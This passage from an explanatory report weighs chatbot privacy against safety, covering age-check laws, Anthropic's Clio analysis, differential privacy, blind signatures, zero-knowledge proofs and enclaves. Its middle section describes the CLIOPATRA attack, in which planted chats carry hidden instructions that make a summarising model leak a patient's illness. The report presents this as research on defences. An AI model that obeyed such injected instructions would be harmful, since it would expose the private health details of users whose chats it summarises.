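The duties are compatible if the company proves that its system works instead of keeping evidence on each user. British law takes this approach by requiring services that publish their own pornography to keep a written record of the kinds of age check they use and how they considered users' privacy when choosing them. In the joint statement's example, a pornography site likewise collects only what is strictly necessary to confirm a user's age, tells users how long it will store the data, and lets them challenge mistakes.

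Australia goes further in its separate law on social media for under-16s. Platforms must destroy the information they collect for an age check once they have used it for that purpose. They also can't make a government ID the only way to pass the check. eSafety doesn't expect them to keep personal information as a record of individual checks, and asks them to document their systems instead.

Some of the conflict remains even when the company deletes the selfie. If parents complain that their 15-year-old got in, the company can show that his account passed a face check on 3 May, but not whether the software misjudged his age or his older brother sat in front of the camera. The company would have to keep a picture of every adult user to settle a few such disputes. It could instead ask the boy to take the check again, and it could learn almost as much about the software by testing it on volunteers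 whose ages it knows.

Reused documents are a harder case. A company that deletes everything after each check won't notice if a hundred teenagers pass with the same borrowed licence. It could keep a scrambled version of the licence number for a few weeks, which reveals less than a picture of the licence but still counts as personal data.

### A ruling against checking everyone

On 14 August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have barred children under 15 from social media. The council found that the ban disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and lacked the legal guarantees to protect that freedom, according to the Associated Press' *France’s top court blocks under-15 social media ban, citing constitutional freedoms* (2026). The digital rights group EFF highlights the council's second objection, that requiring everyone, including adults, to prove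 their age interfered with the right to private life.

Lawmakers had tried to anticipate that objection. The law would have required platforms to use age checks approved by France's privacy regulator, according to Le360's *France's under-15 social media ban blocked by Constitutional Council* (2026), but this requirement was not enough to save the measure. The ruling concerned social media, where people publish and read one another's views, and a court might judge an age check on a sexual chatbot more leniently. President Macron has asked for a revised law that can take effect before spring 2027.

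In the commentary *Thanks for Joining the Movement*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) sees the same two problems in Canada's Bill C-34. French law allowed a review before the ban began, but in Canada, he warns, millions of people may have to verify their age before a court considers whether the safeguards are adequate. A later ruling could end the checks, but it could not retrieve data that thieves had already copied.

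### The policy debate

Child-safety groups focus on the harm to children. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Growing up in the online world consultation response* calls for urgent action on preventable harm to young people, including on AI chatbots. A company can't give children extra protection if it accepts whatever age a user claims. In a survey that DSIT cites, 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check, most often with a false birth date or someone else's account. On this view, the lasting damage a child may suffer matters more than the minute and the selfie an age check requires of an adult.

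Opponents can reply that the selfie is sometimes stolen and the measured benefits are still small. In November the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked witnesses whether the act could still achieve its original aims (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The small benefits could also support stricter enforcement, since many sites have ignored the rules.

Child protection and privacy don't always conflict. When the British government considered age limits for VPNs, which hide a user's location and can get around national age checks, the children's charity NSPCC opposed a ban, arguing that VPNs help children protect their personal information. The government decided not to ban VPNs or restrict them by age, though it may reconsider.

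Privacy groups object mainly that a rule about children applies to everyone. EFF argues that age checks destroy the anonymity that protects whistleblowers, journalists, activists and immigrants. The objection is serious for chatbots because people confide in them, and people with dangerous secrets have the most to lose if their chats are linked to their faces.

The British government says many adults won't have to do anything new to prove their age under its planned social media limit. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) lists accounts that are more than 16 years old, have a credit card attached or are linked to an email address whose owner has already proved their age. This avoids a new face scan by relying on data that companies already hold. It works less well for people who have recently arrived in the country, have no credit card or have deliberately left few traces online. ChatGPT is also too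 new for any account to be 16 years old.

Technology companies want rules that vary with the risk. In *Children Online* (2026), techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, calls for requirements on AI and age checks that are proportionate and based on evidence. OpenAI's approach fits that description because the company infers ages from behaviour and asks for proof mainly from adults it mistakes for minors. Requiring documents from everyone would create many more sensitive records, most of them about people whose age was never in doubt.

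Ofcom's evidence weakens this argument. Current inference systems are unlikely to support a meaningful social media ban at the point of entry, according to *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the regulator's July report. Regulators thus have the least confidence in the method that lets most adults avoid showing a document or having their face scanned.

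The regulators, Ofcom and the ICO, maintain that companies can obey both sets of laws. They require no particular technology, reject methods whose risks to people's rights outweigh the benefits, and point companies to a certification scheme for vendors that meet data protection standards. Leaving the method open also lets companies adopt checks that better protect privacy as these become available, which they could not do if a statute required passports.

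A company unsure which age checks will satisfy regulators has an incentive to collect too much personal data, such as copies of passports, because letting in minors might cost it more than storing too much data. In Britain, the maximum fine for failing to protect children is 10% of worldwide revenue, compared with 4% for breaking data protection law. For a company with revenue of £10 billion, that is £1 billion against £400 million.

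Ofcom could reduce that incentive by saying more precisely which checks are good enough, as it has begun to do with its list of methods for the age limit of 16. It could also encourage checks that many services share. Ofcom plans to consider protections at the app store level in a report due by January 2027. With one check per phone, fewer companies would handle documents, but Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, would have even more influence over what people can use.

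## Can the same safety be had with less data?

Age checks can mostly provide the same safety with less data. A person can prove to a website that they are over 18 without giving it a name, birth date or picture. Misuse monitoring is harder to do with less data because its purpose is to find particular users, and the methods that best hide individuals also hide offenders. Companies can still reduce the data they use by studying conversations in bulk, running models where staff can't read the chats, checking fewer people and deleting the results sooner.

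### What bulk analysis can find

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having its staff read their chats. As *Clio* describes it, the analysis has five main steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as the language and the task, leaving out private details. Ines's question might become "explain how a type of ransomware spreads".
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
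3. The system drops any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see the surviving summaries and some statistics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost Anthropic about $49.

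To test accuracy, the Clio team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. To test privacy, the team used a model to search 5,000 real chats for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. It found such details in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the group summaries.

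A company can find and correct errors in its safety classifiers by analyzing chats in bulk, without knowing who wrote them. Anthropic compared how worrying each group of chats looked with how often its classifiers flagged them. The classifiers were wrongly flagging advice on job applications, combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and programming questions related to security, similar to those Ines asks. They were also missing many translations of sexually explicit text.

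Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't find a single case of extreme misuse, however serious. To catch offenders in safety investigations, Anthropic therefore omits steps 3 and 5 and lets a few authorised employees link the results back to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke the rules. The investigators had to know which accounts to close, and they opened some of the chats to confirm the abuse.

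The research version is stricter. Anthropic tells users that it gives employees no access to raw conversations. But according to Anthropic's account of a pilot with outside researchers, if a study finds a group of chats that break the rules, the company passes the summary to its safety team.

### Can someone get private facts out of the summaries?

An attacker who can add chats to the data may be able to extract private information from the summaries of a system like Clio, which groups and summarizes chats. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. Suppose the system drops groups of fewer than 50 chats, and the attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom. The attacker submits 49 chats that resemble the patient's, with hidden instructions to copy the illness into the summary. If the patient's real chat is grouped with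 them, the group reaches 50, so the system keeps it, and the summary may name the illness.

The researchers hid the chats of invented patients among 1,000 real ones. With Claude models running the system, the attack identified the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A cautious version answered in only 17% of cases but was always right. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms instead of one, it still succeeded for 2% of patients.

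Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that an outsider wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance, and that the planted chats would have to survive random sampling from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher involved in the study, or an acquaintance, could know the plan. The falling success rate supports Anthropic's view that the real system is harder to attack than the copy. But Anthropic's defence then depends partly on the difficulty of planting many chats, and criminals already run networks of automated accounts.

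Google has developed an alternative with a mathematical guarantee, which *Urania* (2025) introduces. The guarantee is differential privacy. In its simplest form, it says that for any two collections of conversations D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any set of results R:

Pr(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′ is in R)

Urania protects privacy by adding random noise, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, including or leaving out one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most about 4%. Planted chats don't weaken this guarantee. Someone with 25 conversations in the data gets less protection, because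 including or leaving out all of them could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(25 × 0.04), or about 2.7.

The same guarantee makes it impossible to find a lone attacker. If an alarm had a 1% chance of going off without the attacker's conversation in the data, adding that conversation could raise the chance to at most 1.04%.

Neither system removes the original chats. A thief or a court can still get them for as long as the company keeps them.

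### How a signature can replace a passport

Age is easier to check privately because the website needs only one fact. An issuer that already knows Ines's birth date, such as a passport office or a bank, can give her a digital statement signed with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The website doesn't have to contact the issuer, so the issuer need not learn which sites she visits.

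Selective disclosure lets Ines prove that she is over 18 without sharing a signed copy of her whole passport, which would reveal her name. The issuer scrambles each fact about her separately and signs the scrambled list. Ines then reveals only the fact that she is over 18 and proves that it belongs to the list. But if she uses the same signature everywhere, two websites could match her visits, and the issuer could recognise the signature if a website shared it.

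A blind signature removes that link because the issuer signs a number it can't see. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the method in the early 1980s. It works with remainders, in this example those left after division by n = 33. The issuer publishes n and e = 3, and keeps d = 7 secret. Raising a number to the power of 3 and the result to the power of 7 gives a number with the same remainder as the original.

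1. Ines picks a random message, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer confirms that she is an adult and signs the 7 by computing 7⁷ = 823,543. The remainder is 28, which the issuer returns.
4. Ines divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14, the signature on her message.
5. She later gives a website the message 5 and the signature 14. The website computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the message, so the signature is valid.

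Step 4 works because the issuer has in effect computed 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves the same remainder as 2. Dividing by 2 therefore leaves 5⁷, which is what the issuer would have returned if it had signed the 5 openly.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the website has seen only the message, 5, and the final signature, 14. The issuer therefore can't recognise the message or signature later, even if the website hands over all its records. It also can't work out the message from the 7, because a message of 10 with a blinding factor of 16 would have produced the same number, as would other pairs.

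The issuer still knows when Ines asked for a proof of age. If she used it a second later, someone comparing the two sets of records could guess that it was hers, so it is safer to collect several proofs in advance. The issuer also has to use one key for all adults, because a special key for Ines would identify her. It can't see what it signs, so it must use that key only to certify that someone is over 18.

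Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret key, so real systems use a value of n with hundreds of digits.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

With blind signatures, Ines needs a new signature for each visit, because websites could match the numbers if she reused one. A zero-knowledge proof lets her use one credential many times, because it shows a website that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

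In a simple version, the website knows the number 25, and Ines wants to prove that she knows a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 33. Her secret is 5.

1. She picks a random number, 7, squares it to get 49, and sends the remainder, 16.
2. The website tosses a coin.
3. If it comes up heads, she reveals the 7, and the website checks that its square leaves 16.
4. If it comes up tails, she reveals 7 × 5 = 35, which leaves 2. The website checks that 2² = 4 matches 16 × 25 = 400, which also leaves 4.

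An impostor can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so they fail each round half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is about one in a million. The website learns nothing about the 5, because in each round it sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by that number, but never both.

Age checks use the same idea to prove a longer statement: "I hold a credential that an approved issuer signed, and the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago." Ines's phone makes a new proof each time, so websites can't match her visits by comparing proofs. They may still recognise her by her IP address, or by her account if she logs in.

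### The EU's age-verification app

The European Commission has published free software that countries can turn into national age-verification apps. According to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the app tells a website only whether the user has reached the required age, and websites can't use it to link a user's visits to each other.

To get the credential, a user can scan a passport and take a video selfie. The phone compares the two itself and sends nothing to an outside server, according to Biometric Update's description of a demonstration. Users can also get the credential with an EU identity card, through a banking app that already has their birth date, or at a service counter.

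According to the European Commission, the pilot began in July 2025 and the app was technically ready by April 2026. The Commission lists Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain as preparing national versions. At that point, zero-knowledge proofs were ready on Android but not on iPhones, so iPhone users would get a batch of single-use credentials instead. These stop websites from linking a user's visits, but if a website showed a credential to the issuer, the issuer could still recognise it unless it had signed it without seeing it (a blind signature).

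If ChatGPT accepted such a proof, an adult the age predictor had mistaken for a teenager could correct the error without showing Persona their face or giving OpenAI their birth date. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services, so chatbot companies may soon have a reason to accept these proofs.

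Proof of age doesn't replace an identity check, which can also help a company recognise someone it has banned. But a related technique might. The phone could combine a secret in Ines's credential with the name of the service, and scramble the two into a pseudonym:

pseudonym = scramble(secret, "Claude")

Ines's phone would compute a pseudonym that was always the same on Claude but different on ChatGPT. A zero-knowledge proof would show Anthropic that the phone had computed it correctly. Anthropic could then ban the pseudonym and recognise Ines if she came back, without knowing her name, but it could no longer tell the police who she was.

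### Objections to anonymous proofs

PPC Land points out that the EU scheme relies on 27 national administrations and reaches only people who download, set up and use the app. A careless issuer could also give credentials to children. To guard against this, the Commission sets criteria for issuers and asks for independent security checks in its April 2026 recommendation (European Commission (2026)). Several competing issuers would reduce the dependence on any one of them, but each additional issuer could also make mistakes.

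The app's dependence on particular phones is harder to fix. The French article *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS* objects that the app obliges everyone to use Android or iOS, making a European public service depend on American companies. Mysterium VPN, which has a commercial interest in criticising age checks, adds that the app required a Google security service on Android, which shut out alternative versions of Android. Governments could support other devices, but the secure chips and checks that make a phone hard to tamper with help stop people from copying credentials.

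People without a suitable phone or document would have to use another method, probably a selfie or a scan, so those with the fewest options would give up the most data. A service counter helps people who struggle with the technology, but not people whose papers the issuer refuses. Countries could issue a physical card or a printed code to people without phones. A code is easier to pass on to someone else, so this would improve access but reduce security somewhat.

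Adults can also sell or lend anonymous proofs of age. If 1,000 adults each sold 20 spare proofs a month, teenagers could make 20,000 visits a month that looked legitimate, and nobody could trace the sellers. Issuers can limit the number of proofs and tie each credential to a chip in the owner's phone, and websites can require the owner to unlock the phone with their face each time. An older brother could still help a teenager get past these measures, but he could also help with a selfie check. An anonymous proof therefore only needs to be about as hard to misuse as existing methods.

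The last objection is that a quick and private check will spread. When a check requires a passport scan, people complain, and companies hesitate to ask for one. A check that takes a second and reveals almost nothing meets less resistance, so governments may require it for more websites. The KIDS Act would cover social media, app stores and games as well as AI services. CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports a plan to use the app to keep under-13s off social media, so many teenagers would need a credential as well as adults.

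Once everyone has the app, a later government could add other facts to it, such as nationality. Cryptography can't prevent that, because it limits what each check reveals but not how many checks there are. A law could list which services may ask for proof and which facts they may request, and require a vote to extend either list. But changing that law would be easier than building the software, so the worry is reasonable, though it is stronger for checks that collect documents.

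### Running the model where the company can't read the chats

In confidential computing, decryption and the model's work both take place inside an enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from everything else, including the company's administrators. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses enclaves for conversations with its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it works:

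1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay knows who the user is but can't read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's identity.
2. The phone asks the enclave's hardware for a signed report on the program it is running. If the program doesn't match a version that Meta has publicly logged, the phone refuses to send anything.
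3. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only it and the enclave have.
4. Inside the enclave, safety classifiers check the message, and the model writes an answer or a refusal.
5. The answer leaves in encrypted form, and the enclave clears its memory without saving anything to disk.

Apple introduced a similar design in 2024, and Google and the start-up Tinfoil also have versions in use, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a protocol that makes a new key for every session, so that someone who steals a long-term key can't read old conversations. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have studied using enclaves to protect users' data and to prevent theft of the model. In May, Christakis and Swire left open whether Anthropic, OpenAI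 and other makers of stand-alone chatbots would follow Meta.

All checks on a chat have to run inside the enclave. There, the model can refuse a request, a classifier can block it, and the software can temporarily stop answering someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards. Gloria Z argues that privacy and preventing misuse are therefore compatible, since a company can force every request through the safety filters without reading it.

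This works for blocking a single dangerous answer, but much less well for investigations. Meta's staff see a chat only if the user reports it, so they would rarely learn of a planned shooting, and Christakis and Swire expect fewer referrals to the police. The enclave also doesn't store conversations, so Meta would have no records of these chats like those Anthropic used to trace the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.

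A company could let the enclave keep an encrypted history of each user, or send a warning when a chat meets a fixed condition, much as OpenAI's zero-retention system for businesses does. Comparing many accounts would need a larger shared store, which would be a more attractive target. Every warning that leaves the enclave weakens the promise that nobody outside knows what the user said, and a government could order the company to widen the conditions for a warning. Experts who inspect the published program might notice the change, but ordinary users would have to rely on them.

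The protection also depends on hardware that few people can inspect. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. Other researchers have broken into enclaves by attaching equipment to a computer's memory. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using enclaves in AI governance is that the hardware is hard to audit. Meta's anonymity protection also fails if Meta and the relay share what they know.

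Incognito Chat's privacy makes it less convenient to use. It accepts only text and keeps no history, so someone who wants help with a long project has to explain the project again each time. Besides goodwill, Meta gains a legal advantage. Several lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, and Christakis and Swire point out that a company that can't read a chat is harder to accuse of ignoring it. Courts may therefore look more closely at how the company designed its filters.

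Running the model on the user's own phone removes the need to trust a data centre. Phones can't run the largest models, but they can run smaller programs, including safety checks. A company could put its age predictor on the phone and receive only "adult" or "minor", so the details of Ines's habits would stay on her phone. Users who control their own devices can tamper with such a check, so it suits protections that most people have little reason to defeat. A filter on the phone that secretly reported chats to the company would monitor users just as a filter on the company's servers would.

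### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Companies can reduce surveillance without new cryptography. The simplest way is to ask for an identity document only when someone wants a risky capability. If 1 million of a service's 100 million users want its strongest hacking tools, checking only those users avoids collecting 99 million identity documents. The company has to define the capability narrowly, or users will soon have to show identification to ask a general question about ransomware. Attackers may also try to do the same work with the unrestricted tools, so the company still needs filters on those.

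A company can also delete data once it has made a decision. In the earlier example of a service looking for people who plan violence, deleting the flags and scores would remove a lasting record against the roughly 99,000 innocent people whom reviewers cleared, and their chats would go back to the normal storage rules. But the company would also lose the evidence on the 45 planners whom reviewers wrongly dismissed.

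Tumbler Ridge shows how hard it is to decide when to delete dismissed cases. Under a 90-day limit, no one could have reviewed the case again in the months before the attack. A company could delete a case immediately if the reviewer finds an obvious mistake, such as a flagged recipe or game, and keep it for several months if the threat seemed real but fell below the threshold. That would protect most innocent users, since only the doubtful cases would stay on file.

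Where a company has to keep data, it can store names and chats separately. Suppose Anthropic kept Ines's verified name in one system, her question about ransomware in another, and the random number linking them in a third. A thief who broke into only one system couldn't match her name to her question. The company could also require two employees to approve each match and record why they needed it. Separation does little against a court order, because a judge can demand all three records. It also doesn't help when a chat reveals who wrote it.

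Outside audits let the public check promises that users can't verify themselves. Before publishing results from its pilot with researchers, Anthropic gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of computing credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one, but they linked one group of chats to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

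The testers had an incentive to succeed, but the test was narrow. It covered only attacks by outsiders working from published data, so Annamalai and colleagues don't think it rules out their attack. It also left out the security of Anthropic's systems and the company's internal use of the tool, including the safety investigations that link back to accounts. Users would learn more about the risks in this report from an audit of both. Auditors could sample flagged accounts and check whether the company had deleted what it promised to, whether each employee who opened a chat had a recorded reason, and how many flags were mistaken. They would have to see some private chats, so there should be few auditors, with limited access.

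Notice and appeal help to correct the mistakes that remain. If Anthropic told Ines that it had flagged her question, she could explain her job, and the company could delete the flag. Telling every suspect immediately would warn criminals, so a company must be able to delay the notice while it investigates. It has less reason to stay silent after it closes the case. Appeals should not require more sensitive data than the original check, or the company can build up a store of IDs like the one thieves took from Discord.

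The table compares how these techniques affect the four parts of the surveillance cost.

| Technique | Intrusion | Theft or error | Use for a new purpose | Changed behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk analysis | Staff read fewer chats, but software still reads them | Summaries reveal little; the original chats remain at risk | Courts and police can still demand the original chats | Probably little change, because the company still holds the chats |
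| Anonymous proof of age | The website learns only that the user is old enough; an issuer still checks a document or record | The website has no ID or birth date to lose; issuers and phones remain targets | The website has little to reuse, but governments may require checks in more places | Less fear of exposure if users trust the proof; some people can't get one |
| Enclaves and models on the user's device | Software checks the chat, but staff can't read it | Very little to steal if nothing is stored; hardware flaws remain | The company has no chats to hand over unless someone changes the system | Potentially the largest improvement, if users believe the promise |
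| Fewer checks, early deletion, separate storage, audits and appeals | Fewer people have to show documents, and fewer flags stay on file | Thieves find less data, and names are harder to connect to chats | Less is available, but courts can demand whatever remains | Depends on whether users know about the limits and trust them |
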